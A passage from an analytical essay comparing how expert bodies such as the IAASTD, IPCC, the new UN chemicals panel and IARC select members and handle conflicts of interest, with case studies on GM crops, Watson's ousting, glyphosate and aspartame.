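The secretariat called for nominations, which governments, companies and campaign groups could all submit. Bureau members based in Washington then met Bank staff to review CVs and match candidates to chapters and regions. Their choices went to the full bureau, which was to weigh geography and gender as well as expertise. When an author dropped out, as many did, the secretariat proposed a replacement and the bureau could object. Scoones calls the nominations "somewhat opaque", and Elliott and colleagues found that the process was unclear even to those selected.

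In mid-2004 the North American branch of the Pesticide Action Network sought authors widely, through mailing lists and direct approaches. Allies later ran a website that followed the assessment and told sympathisers how to review its drafts. Most nominations still came from governments. According to figures cited by Scoones, 68 of the 128 lead and contributing authors listed in a draft of the global report came from North America and Europe.

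Few of the roughly 400 authors were company scientists. Elliott and colleagues mention two Syngenta authors in their account of the walkout. The rules did not exclude company employees, and the firms could nominate people. Most authors were unpaid, and the bureau restricted travel money for those from rich countries, but this is unlikely to have stopped a large company that wanted its scientists there. The firms may have believed that their bureau seats and funding gave them enough influence. If so, they underestimated the authors' influence, since the authors wrote the text and everyone else could only comment on it.

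### The dispute over GM crops

The authors soon reached a stalemate over GM crops. Supporters argued largely from what the technology could do if governments let companies develop it freely. Critics replied that the evidence from farmers' fields was weak and called for great caution. They also raised corporate control, safety rules and patents. A 2007 draft of the African summary warned that patents could put the technology out of reach of farmers and scientists in poor countries. One of the co-chairs told Scoones that nobody trusted anyone else, that one participant kept walking out and that the GM issue was "a diversion".

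Watson stayed out of the authors' quarrels because he wanted them to settle their differences and feel that the text was theirs. He was also moving to a post at the British environment ministry and had less time for daily management. Elliott and colleagues conclude that peer review and side meetings, which had settled conflicts on the climate panel, failed here because the two camps started from different ideas of what agriculture is for.

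Scoones dates the industry's exit to late 2007, and the press reported it in January 2008. Accounts differ on who left. Adam (2008), in the Guardian, named Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF, but Scoones says Monsanto was not directly involved. Elliott and colleagues say the two Syngenta authors resigned and the trade association CropLife then withdrew as a sponsor. The newspapers may have counted firms that took part only through CropLife.

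CropLife explained that its members had been unable to get industry perspectives into the drafts. *Les semenciers se retirent de la lutte contre la faim* (Meunier, 2008) reports that it was also worried about the direction of the project. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta scientist who walked out, gave a fuller account in New Scientist. She accused the draft of "blatant disregard for the benefits of existing technologies" and complained that the organisers had not separated people's perceptions from the scientific facts. "Sadly, social science seems to have taken the place of scientific analysis," she wrote. She objected less to the number of company authors than to the disciplines of the others, a complaint that goes back to the decision in Cork.

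In a press report archived by ibiblio (2008), Jan van Aken of Greenpeace urged the companies to reconsider, arguing that the assessment went far beyond genetic engineering and that it was a shame to leave. Other campaigners were harsher. Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD* (2009) accused the firms of ignoring lead scientists whom they had themselves helped to select. This is fair with regard to the bureau, where the firms had seats and could object to names, though they could not take part in a vote. The same page puts the number of scientists at about 4,000, roughly ten times the number of authors the assessment had.

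Nature's editors also thought the companies were wrong to leave. *Deserting the hungry* (2008) said it was a mainstream view among agricultural scientists and policy-makers that biotechnology cannot by itself reduce hunger and poverty. The editorial cited *Halving Hunger*, a report for the former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan. The report's main recommendations did not include expanding biotechnology, although one of its writers, Florence Wambugu, was perhaps Africa's strongest advocate of the technology. But the editors accepted part of the industry's complaint, calling the draft chapter on biotechnology "undoubtedly over-cautious and unbalanced".

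Elliott and colleagues found little sign that anyone had asked the bureau to persuade CropLife to stay. They think the organisers should have agreed in advance on a code of conduct and a way to settle conflicts.

### Approval in Johannesburg

Governments reviewed the summaries line by line at the final plenary in Johannesburg in April 2008. Australia, Canada and the United States praised the assessment as an important contribution but did not approve the global summary. The US delegation objected that two key findings lacked balance on new technologies, including modern biotechnology. Canada wanted more "balanced and objective analysis" of several claims. Britain approved the summary later. Among the governments that approved, several noted that signing would not affect their position in international negotiations, and a bloc of African countries thought the report included too little on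 building their own capacity.

Many campaigners believed that the three governments held back because they supported GM crops. Scoones adds that the industry's exit made it easier for them to hold back. They are hard to describe as outsiders, though, because the US agriculture department and the head of Australia's agricultural research agency both sat on the bureau, according to IAASTD's *Steering Committee for Consultative Process and Advisory Bureau for Assessment*. Both governments therefore helped approve the authors whose text they later declined to approve. Watson defended the report in press interviews and argued that "business as usual is not an option".

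### Whether the industry lost on the merits

There is a good case that the industry simply lost the argument. It had as many bureau seats as the campaigners and the same power to object to authors. The organisers twice posted drafts online for open comment, and authors had to respond to every point. There was little evidence at the time that GM crops had helped poor farmers, and Nature's editors considered the draft's main conclusion mainstream. The final text was also milder than the dispute suggests. It recommended that biotechnology research follow local priorities, which falls short of rejecting the technology. The companies left before the last negotiations, so nobody knows how much further the wording would have moved towards their position had they stayed.

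The case that membership decided the result depends more on the choice of authors than on the choice of bureau members. Campaigners recruited writers and reviewers systematically, and once the assessment covered traditional knowledge and social science, specialists in those subjects had to write much of it. They were likely to ask about seed ownership as well as yields. This does not show that they were wrong or that they were acting for the campaigners. Some authors who wanted more on social learning and local knowledge also saw editors cut their contributions beyond recognition.

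A second dispute, over computer models of the future of farming, shows how much membership could matter. Modellers from a food policy institute in Washington dominated the modelling group, and African authors complained that it had imposed its scenarios on them. Campaigners thought the models left out the alternatives they favoured, and reviewers found technical faults. The bureau then dropped the work while Watson was away. Elliott and colleagues say the bureau was united, so this was not a victory for the campaigners alone. The decision does show that the bureau could remove a whole strand of the assessment. They report no similar decision on GM crops.

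Scoones does not fully accept either explanation. He asks whether local voices had finally been heard or a different elite had gained the upper hand through diligent campaigning. He notes that farmers had hardly any part in the process and that the groups speaking for them had no formal mandate. He recommends that participants argue openly about their values and assumptions from the start and accept that they may not agree. His evidence is better on the campaigners than on the firms, because he interviewed about 30 people and his list of them includes donors, campaigners, modellers and authors but no company representatives. He also dismisses Keith's argument as naive, although Nature's editors, who had no sympathy with the walkout, shared her view that the chapter was unbalanced.

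The mandate probably influenced the result more than the number of seats each group held. When the bureau chose authors, it already had to find people who could judge every kind of farming by its effects on poverty and the environment. A few more company scientists would not have changed that task, though they might well have produced a better chapter on biotechnology.

The industry also left too late to achieve much. When the opponents of dams threatened to leave, the list of commissioners was still open, and the convenors could meet their demand by adding members. CropLife withdrew after the authors had written their drafts, so only the wording was left to bargain over. Its departure did damage the assessment's standing, and Elliott and colleagues think the publicity undermined the report before it had established any authority.

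Greenpeace wanted governments to make the assessment permanent, but Elliott and colleagues found little support for that elsewhere. The bureau's design attracted more interest, and by 2009 the planners of a new international body on biodiversity were studying the assessment and following some of its procedures.

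## The climate, biodiversity and chemicals panels

Companies and campaigners have no seats on the bodies that run the UN's main environmental panels, although they had seats on the bureau that chose the agricultural assessment's authors. Only governments are members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES), and the panel on chemicals, waste and pollution that governments founded in 2025. Firms and campaign groups can attend as observers and sometimes nominate experts, but they usually need a government's help to block anyone.

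### How the climate panel picks its authors

The IPCC reviews published research on climate change and reports on it to governments every few years. Member governments elect a bureau, led by a chair, and the bureau picks the authors. In March 2025 the IPCC invited governments, observer organisations and bureau members to nominate people for its seventh assessment, according to a letter from the IPCC (2025). An official in the energy ministry makes Britain's nominations, according to the UK government's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025). The bureau may still pick a scientist whom that official passes over if an observer organisation nominates them.

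Each of the IPCC's three working groups has a bureau that chooses the chapter teams. The criteria in PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations* are a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views, a spread of regions, a mix of newcomers and people with IPCC experience, and gender balance. Academics, practitioners and policymakers are all eligible. Governments approve the summary for policymakers after the authors have finished.

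In August 2025 the IPCC (2025) announced that it had appointed 664 experts from 111 countries, chosen from 3,771 nominees. The table compares them with the author teams for the previous assessment and for the current cycle's special report on cities.

| Report | Experts chosen | From developing or transition countries | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth assessment | 721 | 44% | 33% |
| Seventh assessment | 664 | 51% | 46% |
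| Special report on cities | 97 | 54.6% | 53% |

Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* counted the authors the bureaus chose by citizenship and found an even split between the global north and south. To tell whether the bureaus corrected an imbalance among the nominees or reproduced the mix they received, we would also need to know who the other 3,107 nominees were.

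The bureaus had nearly six nominees for each place on the seventh assessment and about twelve for each place on the cities report, which drew 1,201 nominations according to the IPCC, so they could consider region and sex without running short of qualified people. With so many nominees, a government or campaign group that nominates someone has little influence over the result, and either has to persuade the bureau if it objects to someone else's nominee. Views are harder to balance than regions, because a bureau can read a candidate's nationality on a form but has to judge what range of opinion a chapter needs.

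Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from the United States, second only to Britain's 59. The Brussels Times' *EU backs 'science-based multilateralism' at chemical pollution forum* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump announced on 7 January 2026 that the country would withdraw from the IPCC and IPBES. The IPCC had finished choosing authors almost five months earlier, so the withdrawal cannot have reduced the number of Americans nominated or chosen for this assessment. A government that leaves can no longer vote on the bureau or make its own nominations in later rounds, though observer organisations could probably still nominate American scientists.

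### The vote against Robert Watson

Robert Watson, who later directed the agricultural assessment, lost the IPCC chair in a contest between governments. He had led the panel since 1996 and had criticised President George W. Bush's response to global warming. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after Bush took office, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo about the panel to a White House environmental official, according to the document archive Climate Files. The memo included the question, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" CBS News reported that it also included a recommendation to keep supporters of the Clinton administration out of American decisions at IPCC meetings.

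The campaign group NRDC obtained the memo through a freedom-of-information request and published it on 3 April 2002, in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002). ExxonMobil told BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo, that it had only passed it on, and that it had no official position on who should be chair. The same week, unnamed American officials said the White House was unhappy with Watson and supported India's candidate, the energy economist Rajendra Pachauri, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Don't like the message?* (2002).

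Watson could stand without his own government's nomination. Lewis (2002) reported that only India had nominated a candidate by the March deadline, but that the IPCC's staff expected to accept names until the election. Britain wanted Watson to continue as chair or co-chair. Pachauri won on 19 April by 76 votes to 49, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). The total of 125 votes exceeds the 110 member countries Lewis had counted before the election, so her figure was probably out of date.

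In *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002), NRDC said that lobbyists for ExxonMobil and the electricity company Southern had worked with oil-exporting countries in Geneva to gather the majority. NRDC also said the IPCC had always chosen its chair by consensus before. Its account of the lobbying needs some caution because it had campaigned against the removal.

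The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil decided the result. Bush's officials had their own reasons to dislike a chair who criticised the president, and they waited more than a year after the memo's request to replace him "now". The United States also had only one vote. The stated reason for supporting Pachauri, that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate for the first time, probably appealed to many of the governments that voted for him. Still, few candidates can win without their own government's support, and according to Physics Today, Washington's refusal to renominate Watson had effectively killed his chances.

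The published memo embarrassed the White House, but Watson still lost the vote. NRDC warned that the panel would struggle to remain the authority on climate science, but the governments that had supported Watson did not reject the outcome. Six days after the vote, a British minister told the House of Lords that Pachauri was well respected and the panel would be in good hands, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The IPCC (2002) announced that Watson had also pledged his support.

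### Donors to the biodiversity panel

IPBES, whose planners had studied the agricultural assessment, left voting to governments, which decide its work programme, elect its bureau and other bodies, and endorse its reports. A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) design paper for the chemicals panel found that existing panels differ most in whether government representatives or experts serving in a personal capacity make the decisions.

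Where governments control the seats, an outside group may still try to influence a panel by paying for an assessment of a particular subject, which indirectly affects which specialists the panel needs. Under IPBES's financial rules, all the member governments in plenary must approve a contribution of more than $300,000 to a single activity, while the bureau can approve smaller ones. IPEN, an international network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, quotes the rule in *Quick Views on the First Plenary of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel* (2026) and wants the chemicals panel to copy it. IPEN also wants to keep a draft provision that would prevent private contributions from exceeding public ones. Both rules make it harder for a company to decide what the authors will study, though neither determines who should be an author.

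### The chemicals panel's expert committee

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, to which all UN member states belong, called for a new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. A working group of governments missed its 2024 deadline and agreed on a founding document in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025. The delegates left disputed passages in square brackets, which usually mark wording that governments have not accepted.

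The chemicals panel's founding document gives all decisions to a plenary of governments and creates an Interdisciplinary Expert Committee to lead the scientific work. The five UN regional groups will nominate the committee's members, and the committee will help to define the panel's reports and choose the experts who write them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). Influencing the committee's membership is therefore one way to influence who writes the first reports. Some delegates in Uruguay wanted members with policy expertise, but others replied that policy was the plenary's job and that the committee should keep to science. They settled on adding socioeconomic expertise to the list of desirable qualifications.

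Governments also disagreed about whether to admit observers to the committee's meetings. Several wanted to exclude non-governmental groups to protect scientists from vested interests. Others answered that these groups could help developing countries that lacked expertise, and that closed meetings would make the work less transparent. A suggestion to let every government in the panel send observers drew the objection that they would politicise the committee more than anyone else. One delegate pointed out that the committee that reviews persistent pollutants under the Stockholm Convention already admits observers. In the end, the delegates left it to the plenary to decide how the committee's chair might invite observers.

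Governments gave themselves a collective veto over observers at plenary meetings. An organisation already accredited with a UN body qualifies unless a third of the member states object. Other groups need a plenary decision to which no member state objects.

Some outsiders want places on the committee. *A new intergovernmental science-policy panel on chemicals, waste and pollution (ISP-CWP)* (2025), from the Royal Society of Chemistry and Imperial College London, proposes including scientists from civil society as members. Under the founding document, though, a regional group of governments would still have to nominate them.

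### Members with industry ties

The Environment Assembly's mandate called for a panel that could deal with conflicts of interest and also protect commercially sensitive information, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023). These two requirements can conflict, because the panel may need data from the firms whose products it reviews.

In 2023 a group of scientists warned that companies might gain undue influence over the new panel. They pointed to the plastics treaty negotiations, where plastic and petrochemical companies had lobbied at the first two rounds although some scientists and campaigners had advised against letting them in (University of Portsmouth, *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks*). That November, UNEP's staff circulated a first draft of a conflict-of-interest policy, *Proposal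 for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* (2023).

Two campaign organisations, CIEL and IPEN, collected examples from other bodies. They cited a Guardian report that representatives of ILSI, an institute with food-industry backing, had served on a UN pesticide committee and played key roles in European scientific advisory panels. They also cited a Le Monde investigation of 19 experts who lobbied against European rules on hormone-disrupting chemicals, which found that at least half had recent industry ties. Only the first example bears directly on how panels choose members. The 19 experts had appointed themselves, so their case shows how industry can work from outside a panel.

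By the first plenary in 2026, the dispute had narrowed to a few phrases in a bracketed draft. IPEN wanted experts to declare interests from the past four years as well as current ones, and to disclose apparent and potential conflicts as well as real ones. It opposed limiting disclosure to "significant and relevant" interests, arguing that the conflict-of-interest committee should judge what is relevant. It also asked for declarations and the outcome of any investigation to be made public, and for the rules to cover everyone engaged in the work, including partner organisations.

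The four-year rule would probably matter most to the choice of members. A toxicologist who had left a chemical company three years earlier would have to declare that job, which a rule about current interests would not require. Disclosure would not necessarily exclude her, so the committee would have to decide how to handle her case. It might also face objections to scientists who had recently worked for campaign groups. The dispute over Deborah Rice at the EPA suggests that industry would ask for scientists' publicly stated opinions to be scrutinized in the same way.

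IPEN also objected to a draft procedure for protecting commercial secrets. It wanted governments to delete the procedure or reduce it to a statement that information on health and environmental safety cannot be confidential. It noted that neither the IPCC nor IPBES has such a procedure. This comparison is weaker than IPEN suggests, because a chemicals panel may need unpublished company data more than a climate panel does. But a company can supply its data without having an employee on the committee, just as the World Health Organization's cancer agency can hear from interested experts without giving them a say in its verdicts.

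The IPCC offers one model for enforcing a conflict-of-interest policy. The committee that judges conflicts consists of the elected members of the IPCC's executive committee and two people with legal expertise, one each from UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization, according to an IPCC decision. Governments therefore elect most of the committee's members. For the chemicals panel, some scientists have suggested an independent auditor to check that participants follow the rules and that the assessments represent the evidence fairly.

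### A first plenary without rules

The chemicals panel's plenary first met in Geneva from 2 to 6 February 2026. It was expected to adopt rules of procedure, set up a trust fund and decide where the secretariat would be. It did none of these things, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026). Delegates agreed on 12 of the 50 draft rules. They had planned to discuss the expert committee at the end of their second reading but never reached it. The conflict-of-interest policy stayed in draft.

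Governments borrowed one of the Environment Assembly's rules to elect Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile as chair of the chemicals panel and to fill the bureau seats of four regions, whose nominees were unopposed. The eastern European group had more nominees than seats, and its seats remained empty because Russia firmly opposed a vote that its nominee might lose. Colombia then proposed using all the Assembly's rules for the rest of the session, which would have allowed votes. Many governments supported the proposal, but the Asia-Pacific group, Russia, Brazil and others opposed it, and Colombia suspended its motion.

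Governments had already agreed in Uruguay to decide matters of substance by consensus and to allow votes on procedure. Some delegates there had wanted to allow votes on substance as a last resort, so that nobody could use consensus as a veto, while others thought that voting on science would destroy the panel's legitimacy. In Geneva, the dispute over one region's bureau seats showed that a government could hold up the whole panel before any scientific question arose. Earth Negotiations Bulletin could not determine whether the cause was geopolitics, economic interests or a wish to suppress pollution science. The United States, which had announced its exit from the IPCC and IPBES a month earlier, took part and supported the chair's proposal to resume the session later.

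Álvarez Pérez convened an informal meeting on the rules in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October 2026. It drew 145 participants from 90 member governments and the European Union, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026). The plenary has yet to resume its first session, so the panel still has no rules, expert committee or authors. In February one observer called a first assessment in 2030 "very ambitious".

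### Influence without a vote

An advocacy group that cannot vote has most to gain from persuading a government that can. How many governments it needs depends on the decision rule. In 2002 Watson's opponents needed a majority of the countries voting, and their success owed a lot to a rival candidate whom those countries could support for other reasons. Under consensus, one determined government can block a decision, which favours groups that would be happy with delay. A chemical company that fears an assessment loses nothing while governments argue about rules, whereas campaigners who want the assessment need almost every delegation to agree. None of the accounts of the Geneva meeting establishes that a company directed a delegation's position, but a company that wanted delay would have needed to do little to get it.

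Campaigners can also try to settle the rules before anyone is nominated. In its paper for the February plenary, IPEN went through the drafts paragraph by paragraph and asked delegates to keep some phrases and delete others, as a delegation would. An objection to a general rule on past employment is easier to defend than one to a respected scientist, and the rule would apply to every later selection. IPEN still needed governments to take up its wording, and the plenary never reached that stage.

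Observers have little influence when they threaten to leave. The dams commission needed its critics as members, but the governments in Geneva could have carried on without the 232 observer organisations that came. A walkout would still have done some harm, since South Africa had argued in Uruguay that stakeholder participation in the expert committee was essential to the integrity and legitimacy of its work. Other governments might have welcomed it. During the talks, some suggested that observers should need the agreement of two-thirds of the members before speaking, and two delegations wanted the option of private meetings.

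Observers already have less access to part of the negotiation. According to a United Nations notice, the Bangkok meeting was open only to the panel's members and the European Union, each of which could nominate up to two experts. Campaign groups and companies could take part only if a government named one of their people, and otherwise had to brief delegates beforehand. Some observers in Geneva had used the idle hours to organise across disciplines, so that scientists would be ready once governments agreed on the rules.

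## The cancer agency's working groups

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency in Lyon, already has the kind of conflict-of-interest rules that governments are still negotiating for the chemicals panel. Companies and campaign groups may send representatives to the meetings where scientists decide whether a substance can cause cancer, but those representatives may not write the text or take part in the decision.

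Each working group meets for eight days and places a substance in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans), 2A (probably carcinogenic), 2B (possibly carcinogenic) or 3 (not classifiable). The category reflects the strength of the evidence that the substance can cause cancer at all, which IARC calls a hazard. It does not estimate the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure, which is the risk. IARC publishes the reviews as its Monographs. They contain no policy recommendations, but governments use them when deciding what to restrict.

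### How IARC fills a working group

IARC chooses a substance to review before it chooses the working group's members. About every five years an advisory group recommends substances, and since 2003 members of the public have been able to nominate them. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American campaign group, nominated the sweetener aspartame in 2014 and 2019, according to CSPI's *WHO to provide clarity on the link between popular artificial sweetener*. IARC's staff then pick from the advisory group's list.

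The call for experts for the June 2023 aspartame meeting closed nine months ahead, and requests to observe were due four months ahead, according to IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2023). Everyone who attends declares relevant research, jobs and financial interests from the past four years. A compliance officer in the director's office assesses these declarations. IARC does not publish very small interests, such as shares worth up to $1,000 in total.

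About two months before a meeting, IARC posts the names of the likely members so that outsiders can report conflicts of interest that a candidate has not disclosed. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) endorsed this practice (the Preamble is the programme's rulebook). IARC's *List of Participants* (2018) for a meeting about those rules asked the public not to contact or lobby participants and said the agency would reveal any attempt to influence them. An advocacy group can therefore send IARC evidence against a candidate but cannot veto one, and an objection to a candidate's opinions rather than their interests is unlikely to succeed.

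### Four roles

IARC's staff run the meeting and do not write the Monograph. The other participants have one of four roles.

| Role | Who holds it | Drafting | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | A scientist whom IARC has judged free of conflicts | Writes the reviews and the conclusions | Takes part |
| Invited specialist | A scientist with useful knowledge and a conflict of interest | Nothing that describes or interprets cancer data | Excluded |
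| Representative | Someone from a national or international health agency | None | Excluded |
| Observer | A scientist attending for a firm, campaign group, university or other body | None | Excluded |

Only members can chair the meeting or its subgroups, and they decide the classification by consensus. Everyone in the room can read the drafts and may speak if the chair allows it, but observers have the least freedom. Under the guidelines that IARC last updated on 30 March 2026, they must stay silent while the members evaluate the evidence. They may not sit with the experts, even at lunch, or contact them before, during or after the meeting.

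### Glyphosate, 2015

In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic. IARC's *List of Participants* (2015) names 18 members, two of whom could not attend. Most came from universities and public agencies, including the EPA and its Californian counterpart. Aaron Blair, retired from the US National Cancer Institute, chaired the group. Three of the six observers represented the pesticide industry: one each for Monsanto, the Danish manufacturer Cheminova and the European trade association.

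The only invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who drew a part-time salary from the Environmental Defense Fund. The World Commission on Dams had made a scientist from the same organisation a full member, but IARC wanted members without such ties.

Portier's critics objected to his role before, during and after the review. ACSH's *Claims That Criticism of IARC Are Industry-Driven Do IARC More Harm*, from an American group that sides with IARC's critics, says he proposed the review in 2014 and attended the meeting. It says that within weeks of the verdict he became a consultant to two law firms suing Monsanto. Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, confirmed that one such firm had hired him but called most of the accusations against him false.

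IARC's director, Christopher Wild, answered in a letter to members of the US Congress (IARC, 2018). He wrote that the 2014 advisory group, which Portier chaired, had 21 members and recommended more than 80 substances, and that IARC's staff chose the five for the 2015 meeting. The agency knew of no contract between Portier and the lawyers at the time. Nobody at the meeting, including Monsanto's observer, had reported undue influence.

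This is a good defence of the verdict, because Portier could neither write about the cancer data nor take part in the evaluation. It is a weaker defence of how the meeting looked to outsiders, since he could read every draft and speak. IARC also relied on him to declare his interests, though his salary from the campaign group was public. The agency says it published the tie two months before the meeting, but the list gives its posting date as 26 January, five weeks before.

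The most useful testimony came from Monsanto's observer, Thomas Sorahan, who wrote to the company that the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines and that the chairs and invited experts had been ready to respond to all his comments. Le Monde found the email among internal documents that a US court had released.

### The campaign against the agency

The classification threatened Monsanto's business. The European Commission was deciding whether to relicense glyphosate, hundreds of cancer patients were suing the company in the United States, and California decided to label the chemical a carcinogen. In a briefing to its governing bodies, IARC (2018) described "unprecedented, coordinated efforts" to undermine the agency and attributed them largely to the agrochemical industry. The briefing also cited a New York Times report that Monsanto had ghostwritten a critical article in Forbes.

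Individual members also came under pressure. Monsanto's lawyers questioned Blair for almost four hours. Other members complained to IARC that people were pressing them to explain the group's scientific debate, and the agency reminded all parties not to intimidate scientists for serving (IARC (2017)).

In November 2017 Lamar Smith, who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, and his colleague Andy Biggs questioned the evaluation and asked IARC for a witness. When they did not get one immediately, they threatened to end federal support, which had totaled more than $48 million since 1985, according to GMWatch's *IARC rebuts House committee criticisms about glyphosate cancer warning*. Wild declined to send a witness and invited them to Lyon instead. The threat resembled an exit threat, but it targeted the convenor's budget. It came more than two years after the verdict,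 too late to change who sat on the panel, though it might make scientists more reluctant to join the next one.

The critics also accused Blair of withholding unpublished results from the Agricultural Health Study, a long-running project he helped lead. IARC answered that its working groups may use only publicly available studies. The group had considered the project's published results, which showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but other studies of people did show one. The project's 2017 update again found no link. The complaint was therefore mainly about IARC's rule on evidence, which any chair would have had to follow.

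Another critic, setting aside the choice of studies and Portier's presence, told the House Science Committee that the members had evaluated the rodent studies badly by IARC's own criteria. If he was right, the members' independence had not prevented errors, and removing Portier would not have helped.

IARC revised its rules in January 2019. Members must now avoid paid work related to the topic, such as serving as an expert witness, until the final Monograph is published. This looks like a response to the Portier affair, but the advisory group's recommendation refers to members, and Portier was an invited specialist, so read literally it would not have covered him.

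### Aspartame, 2023

IARC's working group assessed aspartame's hazard from 6 to 13 June 2023. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), run by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, advises on safe levels of intake. It assessed the risk from 27 June to 6 July. The working group's 25 members, from 12 countries, classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence linking it to liver cancer in people, according to a joint summary by IARC and JECFA (2023).

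IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024) shows how the agency's rules applied to people tied to industry and to advocacy groups. Three observers were consultants with funding from the drinks or sweetener industry. A fourth, Thomas Galligan, worked for CSPI, the group that had nominated aspartame. An employee of a sweetener company withdrew. The only invited specialist, Junko Ishihara, had a distant industry tie through a food company that supported her university unit and had an agreement with the Ajinomoto Group, which had an interest in aspartame.

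Three more observers, Antonio Agudo, Sue Barlow and Felicia Wu, could not help classify aspartame in Lyon but weeks later sat on JECFA as full members, deciding with the rest of the panel how much of it people could safely consume. IARC's list shows no declared interests for any of them.

Comparing the two panels cannot reliably show whether membership affects findings, because the panels asked different questions. A substance may be able to cause cancer and still pose little risk in the amounts people eat.

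The US government objected to holding a second review, not to the review's members. According to Medical Xpress (2023), its health department warned the WHO in 2022 that simultaneous and possibly conflicting reviews would "seriously undermine" confidence in science. Even when a government cannot choose IARC's members, it can argue that another panel should do the work.

### The 2026 procedure

That argument came up again in May 2026, when IARC asked the member governments on its Governing Council to endorse a new procedure for working with the WHO. IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026) gives the WHO three weeks to comment on the substances IARC proposes to evaluate. The WHO may ask IARC to withdraw a substance if the WHO has recently assessed its risk or is about to, and thinks IARC's review would add nothing. For substances in food, IARC must agree on the timing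 with JECFA's staff. IARC's director still makes the final decision on what to evaluate.

Belgium, Germany, Norway and South Korea supported the procedure, according to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026). The US delegate said JECFA and similar committees should have the primary role on food, including whether it causes cancer, and asked for a year's delay. The chair concluded there was no consensus, and the Council only took note of the progress.

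An IARC official told the meeting that the agency had not changed how it runs working groups or handles declarations, and the 2019 Preamble remains in force. The procedure could still affect who judges a food additive, because a substance that IARC leaves to JECFA goes to a panel with different members.

### Ties to firms and ties to campaign groups

Under its written policy, IARC regards a grant from any private source, whether a company or a charity, as a potentially significant conflict if it supports the expert's own research or position. The working-group lists for glyphosate and aspartame allow a small check on whether IARC follows this policy.

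| Participant | Declared tie | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Egeghy, glyphosate | Industry-funded travel and other support averaging under $2,000 a year | Member (did not attend) |
| Christopher Portier, glyphosate | Part-time salary from a campaign group | Invited specialist |
| Junko Ishihara, aspartame | Research support from a company linked to Ajinomoto | Invited specialist |
| Thomas Galligan, aspartame | Full salary from a campaign group | Observer |
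| Susan Elmore, aspartame | Consulting fees and travel from the drinks industry | Observer |

Nobody with a substantial tie to either camp became a member, and a small industry tie did not disqualify Egeghy. The middle rows give the industry some grounds for complaint. Portier's salary tied him much more closely to one camp than Ishihara was tied to the other, yet both were invited specialists, a role that nobody on a company's payroll held at either meeting. IARC could reply that Portier's employer sold no rival product, and that Galligan's group, which had nominated aspartame for review, got only an observer. Two meetings are too few to establish a bias.

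### What exclusion gains and loses

Barring experts with conflicts of interest from drafting was IARC's best defence when it was attacked, because it could show that Portier had not decided anything. The rule also removes the threat of a walkout like CropLife's, since Monsanto had no seat on the glyphosate group to give up. *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018) goes further and argues that only experts without conflicts should resolve disputes over the science. That works only if people agree on what counts as a conflict, and in the glyphosate dispute they did not.

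Keeping industry out of the working groups did not bring acceptance. Industry attacked the agency, and the American Chemistry Council still listed conflicts of interest among its concerns when IARC revised the Preamble. Giving Monsanto a seat might not have brought acceptance either, since companies had seats on the agricultural assessment and still left.

The main drawback is that the group loses knowledge. The glyphosate group had a review article, co-authored by a Monsanto scientist, that drew on 14 rodent studies. The members decided that the article and its supplement gave too little detail for them to check the conclusions, and they changed the draft to reflect this. Someone who had worked on those studies might have filled the gaps, but the members would have had to take that person's word for data that outsiders could not examine.

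IARC has since tried to obtain company data without making company scientists members. The 2019 rules let companies release unpublished studies through regulators, and the aspartame group could use material that the European Food Safety Authority had collected in 2011. But a company toxicologist who spots a mistake can raise it only during the earlier discussion, if the chair permits, and not while the members are weighing the evidence, when it may matter most.

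The rules also cover financial interests better than strong opinions. A publicly funded scientist who has spent years arguing that a chemical is dangerous may have no financial conflict to declare, although IARC asks experts, in a published code of conduct, to disclose "interests and biases" and tell their fellow members about them. Since 2019, someone unconnected with a study must write or check its summary, which limits members' influence over how their own work is treated. Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would remove many of the people who know the subject. Some nuclear panels have tried the opposite approach and deliberately included declared opponents.

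The case for excluding scientists with a stake in the outcome is fairly strong for IARC because its question is narrow and much of the evidence is public. These scientists can still attend and speak, so the members hear at least some of what they know. The case would be weaker for a panel that depended on evidence only companies held, or for one that had to recommend policy, because affected groups have a better claim to a say in policy.

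## Nuclear energy: seats for declared opponents in Britain and Germany

In 2001 Britain's environment minister, Michael Meacher, set up a committee on radiation and deliberately gave seats to some of the fiercest critics of the official view. He made campaigners and companies full members, whereas IARC lets them only observe its working groups. The critics took their seats but broke with the committee at the end. Germany's parliament reserved seats for environmental groups on a nuclear waste commission, which first met in 2014, but most of the groups refused to take part.

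### Who sat on the British committee

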